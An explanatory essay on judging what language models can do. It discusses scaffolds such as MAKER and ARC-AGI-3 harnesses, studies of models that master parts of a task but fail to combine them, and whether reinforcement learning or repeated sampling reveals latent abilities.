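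The calculation assumes that the right answer is the most common one at every step. If at some step the model gives the right move only 40 percent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, voting with a required lead of three reduces the chance of a correct decision to 23 percent, and a lead of four reduces it to 16 percent. One such step in a million would probably ruin the solution. Before the full run, the researchers tested the model twice on ten thousand sampled steps and found none that it got wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning, and the researchers found that this made two wrong answers at the same step less common.

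Unlike picking the best of many attempts, voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. MAKER could therefore in principle be used on problems its operators can't check, as long as they can break those problems into steps the model usually gets right.

The ability to solve the puzzle with 20 discs belongs to MAKER, not to GPT-4.1 mini alone. An agent can complete the whole task if it would make the right next entry on any partly finished page, and the model comes close to meeting this condition. But MAKER always gives it a clean page, showing only the current position and the last move. If the model worked alone, its own earlier moves would fill the page, and models become less reliable as their input gets longer. MAKER therefore supplies two things the model lacks on its own, a way to keep its work in a usable form and a way to catch its mistakes.

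### Models that had the algorithm and still failed

Meyerson and colleagues adapted their prompts from a much-discussed Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which models had to solve the puzzle in a single answer. The study tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. All the models did well with a few discs, began to fail at seven or eight, and hardly ever succeeded with a few more.

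The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Performance didn't improve, and the models failed at about the same number of discs. This may be because the models had already learned the algorithm for such a famous puzzle. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle about swapping rows of checkers, and again found no meaningful improvement.

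Several critics replied that the study had measured something other than reasoning. Alex Lawsen, who credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests could not "distinguish reasoning from typing". The number of moves grows so fast with each added disc that a full list may not fit into an answer. Some instances of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution. When models could answer with a program instead of a list of moves, they wrote a correct one for 15 discs.

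The objection about the river puzzle was a good one, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger instances from a revised version of their paper. The objection about length is much weaker. A solution for eight discs has 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40, well before they reached the length limit. In later tests with up to eight discs, reported in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the limit, so it can't have been the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle in stages, with a shorter answer at each, and still failed at around eight discs.

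Accumulating error explains part of the sudden drop. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disc puzzles. If the error rate per move is constant, adding a ninth disc roughly squares the chance of success, to about 3 percent, because it doubles the number of moves. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 discs and only after more than 100 moves with 10.

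The program for 15 discs is harder to interpret. A model that writes it can state the algorithm exactly, but a computer still has to run the program to produce the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. They compare this to a teacher who makes students integrate by hand although software would give the answer at once. Excluding tools is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but someone who only wants the list of moves has no reason to care how the model gets it.

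Together, the Apple experiment and the million-move result suggest that the models in the Apple experiment had the algorithm and could make any particular move. A weaker model made every move correctly when it started each time from a clean description of the position. The form of the algorithm may also have mattered. Shojaee and colleagues supplied the textbook algorithm, which is recursive. Moving eight discs requires moving seven out of the way, which requires first moving six, and so on. Following it requires remembering which of these nested tasks is under way, while the alternating strategy, which also solves the puzzle, requires remembering only the last move.

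The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the number of discs at which they failed is no guide to what current models can do.

### The same model called twice

MAKER adds so much to the model that it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to the model itself. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025) used about the simplest scaffold possible. It tested models that accept both images and text on three kinds of task, each combining a visual skill with a textual one. In one of them, the model had to solve a written problem shown as an image. In the direct condition, the model received the image and the question together. In the other, the researchers called the same model twice, first to copy out the text in the image and then to solve the problem from its copy.

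Two calls usually worked better than one. Meta's Llama 3.2 11B solved 64 percent of a set of school mathematics problems in one call and 81 percent in two. On a task of adding up playing card values under certain conditions, its score rose from 11 to 44 percent. The researchers only set the order of the two steps and separated them, without using voting or an outside source of answers.

This is good evidence that Llama had both skills and often failed to combine them. Telling it to combine them in a single prompt raised its average over the tasks only from 47.6 to 48.6 percent, compared with 67.7 percent for two calls. Other models gained more from the same kind of prompt. Training Llama on the card sums raised its direct score to 72 percent, well above its two-call score, but after training on the written problems it still scored lower than with two calls.

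The gap was not universal. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model from Alibaba, scored only 0.4 points higher on the written problems with two calls, probably in part because its developers had trained it on pictures of forms and invoices. Molmo-7B counted objects in photographs correctly 59 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 25 percent of the time when it had to list the objects first and then count the list.

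Failure on the parts of a task is evidence against a model's ability to do the whole task only if the model uses those parts to do it. The researchers divided counting into two sensible steps, but Molmo was poor at both and evidently doesn't count that way. An evaluator who had tested only those steps would have underestimated its ability to count.

### Does the score belong to the model?

Scaffolds also affect the headline scores of the strongest models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, introduced a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1 percent.

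By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent. That score came from GPT-6.2 Astra in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize had found a similar difference in September with the previous version, GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Depending on how much it reasoned before acting, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and between 96.7 and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. Its lower scores in the standard set-up were therefore mostly due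 to the information it lost between moves.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference, in its title, to the harness (another name for a scaffold). If that were right, other models should do about as well in the same set-up. But in July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these two features raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to only 38.3 percent on the public games. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on a different set of games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the set-up alone to explain, and preserving a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good.

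The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that developers built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them. This distinction fits this reading, because a harness with knowledge of the games would supply part of the ability, while a setting that stops software from discarding the model's reasoning removes an obstacle.

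The comparison with people supports the same conclusion, at least for memory. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. When the software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. But the human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, so ARC Prize treats a third set of runs, in which GPT-6 Astra could write and execute programs, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

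Evaluators can therefore fairly credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the 100 percent, as long as they add that it was keeping its reasoning between moves. If the set-up counts as a background condition because testers vary it, the 70.3 percent is also the model's result. Unlike the higher score, it measures how well the model decides what to write down when it will lose everything else. Someone who plans to use the model through software that discards its reasoning should go by the lower number. The model can't be scored without any scaffold, because weights can't play a game until software feeds them the screen and carries out their moves.

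### Who chose the steps?

When Jones adds two long numbers on paper, we credit her, not the paper, with the sum. The paper stores her marks, but she decides what to write, where to look next and when to stop.

In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of calculating enormous tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple instructions, and several dozen workers filled in the numbers. These workers did most of the arithmetic but only needed to know how to add and subtract, and taking part in the project didn't enable any of them to calculate a logarithm.

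The calls to GPT-4.1 mini in MAKER resemble these workers, since people decided what each call would do. GPT-6 Astra with its notes is more like Jones. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning its moves. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then added others for combat and for moving guards. The software stored and ran all this, but nobody had told the model how to divide up the problem.

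A model can also learn to organise its own use of a store. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports training models to use external tools by issuing commands, for example to search earlier text for a pattern. On some tasks, the models could then solve problems much larger than those in their training, although they improved less on the Tower of Hanoi. The tendency to consult the store was in the models' weights, just as Jones's habit of writing down the carry is her own.

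Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into MAKER's prompts, but they report that it is the one models suggest most often when nobody provides one. GPT-4.1 mini may therefore have been able to choose the steps itself, though the experiment didn't test this. The researchers also tried a version for multiplying large numbers, in which some model calls split the problem into simpler parts and others voted on the proposed splits. They describe the results as promising. In this version the model chose the parts, but people had still decided that the system would work by splitting and voting.

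Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, went further and asked models to build the entire scaffold. Each model wrote its own software for playing ARC-AGI-3, tried it on five games, and revised the code twice. Scores across the 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. Systems that people had helped to design did better still, and a scaffold that played well could get worse when the model revised it. Designing a good decomposition is evidently a separate ability, which a model can lack even if it is excellent at the individual steps. A model that builds a working scaffold unaided deserves much more credit for the resulting score than GPT-4.1 mini does for its million moves.

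## Experiments on models that have the parts but not the whole

When a model fails at a whole task, it is often hard to tell whether it has mastered the parts, because few people know exactly what its training data contained. It may never have practised one of the steps, or it may have seen the whole task solved many times. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing operations, teaching a model each one separately, and testing it on combinations it can't have practised.

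### Combining invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions that each change a string of characters in a fixed way. One removes adjacent duplicates, so "book" becomes "bok". Another doubles every letter, so "bok" becomes "bbookk". Order matters when a problem combines them, because doubling the letters of "book" before removing duplicates gives "bok" instead of "bbookk". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't guess what a function did from its name.

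The researchers first taught the model all 25 functions, one at a time. They showed it the definitions, collected its correct worked answers, and trained it on those answers with the definitions deleted, so that it had to memorise what each function did. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The training and test problems used different groups of functions, so the model had learned every function in the test but had never been trained to combine those functions.

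One version of the model practised only single functions in this second stage. It reached about 90 percent accuracy on them, but stayed below 25 percent on problems that nested two functions and near zero on three or more. Accumulating error can't account for this, since 90 percent accuracy per function would give 81 percent for two and 73 percent for three. The string that one function passes to the next may be unusually long or odd, which could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. In more than half of its answers to problems with three functions, the model ignored the combination altogether, for example by working out just one function, and in more than a third it misread how the functions were nested.

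Another version was trained on problems with two nested functions, but never more than two. Its accuracy still rose from 5 to about 30 percent on problems with three functions and from 1 to 15 percent on problems with four. None of its answers ignored the combination any longer, and its most common mistake was now misapplying a single function.

Practice on combinations was not enough by itself to improve the model much on longer ones. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same two-function problems instead of using reinforcement learning, its accuracy on three-function problems improved by less than one percentage point.

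Learning to nest string functions also helped with Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17 percent of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with no further Countdown practice, raised this to 35 percent, while the same training on single functions raised it only to about 20 percent. A model that had learned to nest string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. For the model that knew the basics, something general had carried over, perhaps a way of combining skills or just a habit of working through every step.

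### Two measurements of a model's starting point

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities or only amplifies existing ones depends on the model's state before training, and proposes two ways to measure that state.

*Primitive coverage* is how reliably the model performs each step when the tester names the operation and supplies the input. Qu scores a task by its weakest step, so a model that performs three steps with 99, 97 and 60 percent accuracy has a coverage of 60 percent. *Full-solution support* is the extent to which sampling the model within a feasible budget produces complete correct solutions. Qu estimates it by pass@k, using the largest feasible k.

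If coverage and support are both high, the task is in the *amplification* regime, where training only needs to make existing successes more frequent. If coverage is high but support is low, the task is *composition-limited*, because the model has the parts but rarely combines them. If both are low, the task is *acquisition-limited*, and the model probably has to learn some of the parts first. High support with low coverage suggests that the tester has chosen the wrong parts. Molmo is a likely example, since it counted objects better when it answered directly than when it listed them first.

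These regimes differ by degree. A model that succeeds once in five attempts and one that succeeds once in a hundred thousand both have some chance of success, but the second is far harder to train. The boundary also depends on how many attempts the training method allows for each problem.

### Two operations on five digits

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 58214, F gives 82145, and G then gives 12145. In the opposite order, the result is 82148. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checked every intermediate string and the final one.

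Three small models learned F and G separately. Some copies were also trained on 100 or 300 worked combinations before all the copies went through the same reinforcement learning. Qu tested each copy on 150 new combinations, with 64 samples per problem. The results from after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

| Model | Combined examples | Before: pass@1 | Before: pass@64 | After: pass@1 | After: pass@64 |
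|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| | 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| | 300 | 96.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| | 300 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 86.8% | 97.1% |

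*Success on new combinations before and after reinforcement learning, for models that performed F and G separately with 100 percent accuracy*

Without combined examples, each of the three models failed all 9,600 attempts, so its average success rate on these problems was very probably below 0.03 percent. The prompt stated which steps to take, but the models failed even the problems that required only two. By the engineer's standard, all three could nevertheless do the task.

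Reinforcement learning then helped Gemma but not the two Qwen models, which apparently produced no correct solutions for it to reward. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, a test of 150 problems would have about a 64 percent chance of including none that Gemma could solve. The test before training was too small to reveal the successes Gemma later learned from.

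A hundred combined examples were enough for both Qwen models to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning then multiplied their successes. The examples probably taught something narrower than a general ability to combine operations, because only 22 possible orders of two to four operations include both F and G, and 300 examples can cover each about 14 times.

Learning both operations first still helped. Qu gave the same combined examples to models that had learned only F. After 100 examples, these models solved no problems, even with reinforcement learning, whereas the models that knew both operations solved between 5 and 55 percent at the first attempt. After 300 examples, the models that had learned only F solved less than 1 percent at the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17 and 40 percent.

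These last models scored between 0 and 1 percent when asked to perform G by itself, although they performed it correctly inside some complete solutions. They had apparently learned G only as a step in the middle of a combination, so testing the steps separately couldn't detect it. They gained from reinforcement learning despite having almost no measured coverage, while the two Qwen models with perfect coverage but no combined examples gained nothing. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that coverage helps predict the effect of training once support is known.

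### The handoff curve

To find out where a model gets stuck, Qu proposes giving it the first t steps of a correct solution and measuring the probability H(t) that it finishes the rest. The handoff curve plots H(t) against t. H(0) is the model's success rate without help, and the *composition gap* at t is H(t) − H(0).

Suppose a model solves 5 percent of four-step problems alone but 90 percent when it receives the first two steps. The model can evidently continue a solution, so it probably struggles to start one or to manage the whole sequence.

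A gap can also arise simply because less work remains. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, independently, it completes four steps 66 percent of the time and the last two 81 percent of the time. The gap is 15 points, even though the model has no special trouble combining steps. A tester should compare the curve with the one predicted from the model's accuracy on separate steps. For a model with perfect accuracy on F and G separately, the predicted curve is flat at 100 percent, so an accumulation of errors that those separate tests would reveal can't explain the failures in Qu's experiment.

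The curve is similar to the test suggested earlier for long addition, in which a model receives a forty-digit sum with seventeen columns already done. For the curve, however, the model has to finish the whole task, not just the next step, and a tester can vary what the model receives. If the model succeeds when told the next operation but fails when it sees only the current string, it can perform the operations but has trouble choosing between them. Qu defines the curve but doesn't report one for the three models.

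A high H(t) also doesn't show whether the model could have produced the first t steps. If it never starts the task correctly, only someone who can start it can make use of the model's ability to finish.

### What training on the parts is worth

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions about invented people. Some questions required facts memorised in training, some required facts supplied in the prompt, and the combined task required both. For example, the prompt names a magazine's new editor, and the model has to recall who her business partner is and what he does.

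After learning the two skills separately, the model answered about 35 percent of combined questions of a familiar form and 24 percent of those involving a kind of relationship absent from its training questions. A model trained directly on combined questions scored 90 percent on the familiar form and 18 percent on the unfamiliar relationships. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the model that had learned the skills separately, especially on unfamiliar relationships, but barely changed the model trained directly on combined questions. It also did little for models that had learned only one of the two skills.

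Cheng and colleagues say a model must have the separate skills before it can learn to combine them. Qu's models that began with only F are a partial exception, since they learned some use of G from the combinations. But both studies support the weaker claim that models learn the whole much more easily once they have the parts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training on 50 combined examples clearly improved performance, and training on 12,800, less than a tenth of those available, worked about as well as training on all of them.

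The September 2026 study *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by He, Li and colleagues, trained one copy of a model only on separate steps and another only on combined tasks, for the same number of training updates. The tasks involved simple data structures. A separate step might be inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might also require the model to delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

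Models that practised separate steps improved slightly on combined tasks that repeated one operation, but little or not at all on tasks that alternated insertions and deletions. When a task split into branches that the model later had to merge, accuracy was nearly perfect on the separate steps but fell almost to zero on the longer combined tasks. Practice on combined tasks usually improved performance on both the combined tasks and the separate steps. In a small test with software tools, He and colleagues found the same pattern. A model that had practised one call at a time did poorly on requests that needed several.

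They explain this with an inequality:

probability of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's average error rate on separate steps. C is the average number of times a situation comes up in one correctly executed task, divided by that situation's share of the training on separate steps, for the situation where this ratio is largest.

Suppose that deleting an item from a list the model has just changed makes up 1 percent of the separate practice but comes up three times in every combined task. If no other situation has a higher ratio, C is 3/0.01 = 300. A model that gets these deletions wrong one time in ten and everything else right has an average error rate of 0.1 percent, so it would score very well on a test of separate steps. By the inequality, it could fail up to 30 percent of combined tasks, and if its errors were independent, it would fail about 27 percent.

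The inequality gives no guarantee if the combined task includes a situation that never occurs in separate practice. For example, a model may have several unfinished branches and have to choose which to continue, which can't happen when there is only one step to take. The model could then get every separate step right and still fail every combined task. The reverse inference is safer, because the first step of a combined task is also a separate step, and a model that usually completes the task must usually get that step right.

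Mastery of the parts is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the whole task now, but much better evidence that it could soon learn to. This is encouraging for a developer who wants the capability, though the bookkeeper still can't use the model for the whole task.

### Why some models learn to combine and others don't

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. They taught a model to solve short problems in an unfamiliar arithmetic, in which the numbers from 0 to 10 have new names and results wrap around at 11. They then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Although the model could solve the individual problems, it improved on the chains only if its earlier training had included chains of two.

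The most likely explanation is that the models differed in how often they could produce correct solutions before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on two nested functions, and it could already solve many of those problems given enough samples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used longer chains from the start, so their model may have produced almost no complete solutions for training to reward. Cheng and colleagues' result also fits this explanation, because their model already answered a quarter to a third of combined questions before reinforcement learning.

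*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports the same explanation with an experiment on chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3 percent. A model first trained on worked combinations started at about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning with half as much text raised its accuracy to about 50 percent.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve hard problems by building on its successes at easier ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model to simplify strings by rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". At the two hardest levels, it solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 samples each, because applying the rules one by one took more text than the model was allowed to write. Reinforcement learning on easier problems taught it valid shortcuts, such as replacing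 "bae" directly with "a". It could then solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 samples, though it had never practised at those levels. So even if a model rarely or never solves a problem when sampled, that doesn't prove that training on other problems can't teach it to.

Whether models can combine skills also depends on the kind of task. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each skill but mostly failed problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills. But in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that learned to write programs simulating moving objects went on to solve 60 to 70 percent of some unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. The paper argues that such programs can be combined by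 merging their modules, whereas combining mathematical skills may require a new line of reasoning.

The choice of combined examples also matters. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that a handful of examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts achieved nothing. (For example, a model asked to turn a picture upside down twice can answer correctly by leaving it unchanged.) In their experiments, which included a model with 32 billion weights, later reinforcement learning preserved the ability to combine steps but didn't extend it to longer combinations. That result still conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' gains on three and four functions, and the difference in starting points doesn't obviously explain the conflict.

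### Combining skills from examples in a prompt

All these experiments changed the model's weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, kept them fixed and put examples of each separate skill in the prompt, usually with a few examples of the skills combined. An asterisk before a pair of words meant the model should replace each word with its opposite, and a hash sign after the pair meant it should swap them. With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor".

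For most of the 12 open models, more examples of the separate skills made the combined task harder. The average accuracy of one version of Llama fell by 7.5 percent as the number of examples of each skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and adding examples of an operation made them more likely to perform only that one. They were apparently matching the question to whichever examples looked similar. More examples of the combined task did help.

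Writing out the intermediate result in the combined examples helped some models and not others. The researchers then labelled each example with its place in the sequence. An example of swapping, for instance, had "???" as step one, the input as step two and the output as step three. With 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination, this format gave the best result for 10 of the 12 models. The accuracy of the largest first-generation Llama rose from 63 percent with plain examples to 76 percent.

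The labels only indicated where each skill belonged and added no information about opposites or swapping. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that succeeded reliably with the labelled prompt would have the combined ability, since its weights stayed the same. It is less clear whether the labels removed an obstacle or supplied the ability, because the order of the steps is part of the method. Liu, Xu and colleagues also used fairly old models and did not test the most capable ones available at the time.

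### What counts as a part

These results all depend on how the researchers divided the task. Yuan and colleagues counted the string functions as the parts, so a model that knew all the functions had all the parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 of the same functions but also counts the ways of routing inputs to them as basic skills. On that division, a model that knows every function but can't pass the output of one to the next is missing a part. The same model's failure is therefore composition-limited on the first division but may be acquisition-limited on the second.

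The separate skills in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were already fairly complex. Questions that relied only on memory, or only on the prompt, could require a chain of two to five facts, so the model had practised linking facts before it was given a combined question. It still had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt. Qu's models had never performed F and G in the same answer, which may be why they started from zero.

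A list of parts also leaves out how they fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that the shape of a solution affected how soon models learning Countdown mastered it. The models mastered balanced expressions, such as (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble with those that branch to the right, such as 3 − (4 ÷ (5 + 6)). Both examples use three operations on the same four numbers, so a test of the operations alone would rate them equally difficult.

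The experimenters knew what the parts were because they had invented them. Nobody has an agreed list of the parts of writing a legal brief or finding a flaw in a program, and a strong model may do these tasks in a way that no list anticipates. Most of the models were also small. Qu's had between one and two billion weights, and Yuan and colleagues' had eight billion. Larger models have seen far more combinations in training and might well handle F and G without any special examples, so the failure rates can't be used to predict how current systems would perform. Still, one clear case of a model of any size that has the parts but fails at the whole is enough to show that having the parts doesn't guarantee having the whole. To learn whether a particular large model can do a realistic task, an evaluator has to test the whole task.

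## Repeated sampling and small prompts as evidence of latent ability

Even a test of the whole task can miss a capability. A model that answers wrongly on its first attempt might answer correctly on its fortieth, or after someone types the first word of the answer. Neither method changes the model's weights, so success looks like evidence that the ability was already there. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the success.

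### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after this training to investigate whether it gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones show more often. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. They also tested programming and questions about images, but with starting models that had already had some post-training. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

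The trained models did much better on first attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. At 128 attempts on the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it as training went on.

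| Training steps | New olympiad problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

As training continued, accuracy on the first attempt kept improving, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts mostly fell. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model, and that training had made some of it more frequent and the rest less frequent. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts tested.

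Their own data contain exceptions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, six versions of the model, each trained with a different algorithm, all stayed slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model never did. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also found the crossover with the newer Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. The trained version led by 19.8 to 10.3 percent on the first attempt and by 51.9 to 43.3 percent at 64 attempts. At 256 attempts, the two were level at about 61 percent.

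### Training that extends what large samples reach

The usual training algorithm has a built-in reason to stay within what the base model can already do. For each problem, it samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

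Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a curriculum around this gap. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. They then chose 20 problems near that boundary, trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to them, and applied reinforcement learning to a wider set. After three such rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

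Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem 256 times, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, because 38 cases that the starting model had solved became unsolved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of failing every attempt in any particular set of 256.

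Cai and colleagues report a starting score of zero for Qwen3-8B on first attempts at the AIME 2024 problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20 percent for its base version. Something in the test conditions may have held the models back, in which case part of the gain came from removing that obstacle. Because a stronger model supplied worked solutions in every round, the result also doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

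In the string-simplification experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a model learned without a teacher to solve problems it had never solved in 1,024 attempts. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough to work through one step at a time, but hardly any longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut that nobody had shown the model.

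Much ordinary training has more modest aims. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small mathematics model solved only after reinforcement learning. Before that training, it got them all wrong when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled the earlier model's answers instead, it was right 23.5 percent of the time and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. In another small model, much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. The share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5 to about 18 percent, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. Only much longer training clearly raised the share correct in any format, from 30 to 41 percent.

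When a model already solves the training problems now and then, reinforcement learning mostly makes it solve them more reliably. It can also teach the model to solve harder problems when easier ones or a teacher provide a route to them. A high pass@k in the base model is therefore fair evidence that training didn't create the successes, but whether the base model was *able* to solve the problems is a separate question.

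### What a high pass@k can hide

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 1 percent of the time. Over 256 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | practically 100% |
| 5% | 56% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
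| 20% | 97% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

On pass@256, a model that is right one time in a hundred scores almost as high as one that is right one time in five. If ability requires reliability, as Harding and Sharadin argue, this metric discards most of the relevant information.

This also makes the crossover less surprising. Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 5 percent of the time, and after training it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never. Its pass@1 would rise from 5 to 45 percent, while its pass@256 would fall from nearly 100 to 50 percent. The base model could solve more of the problems given enough attempts, but anyone with a single attempt should prefer the trained one. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to measure how useful it is.

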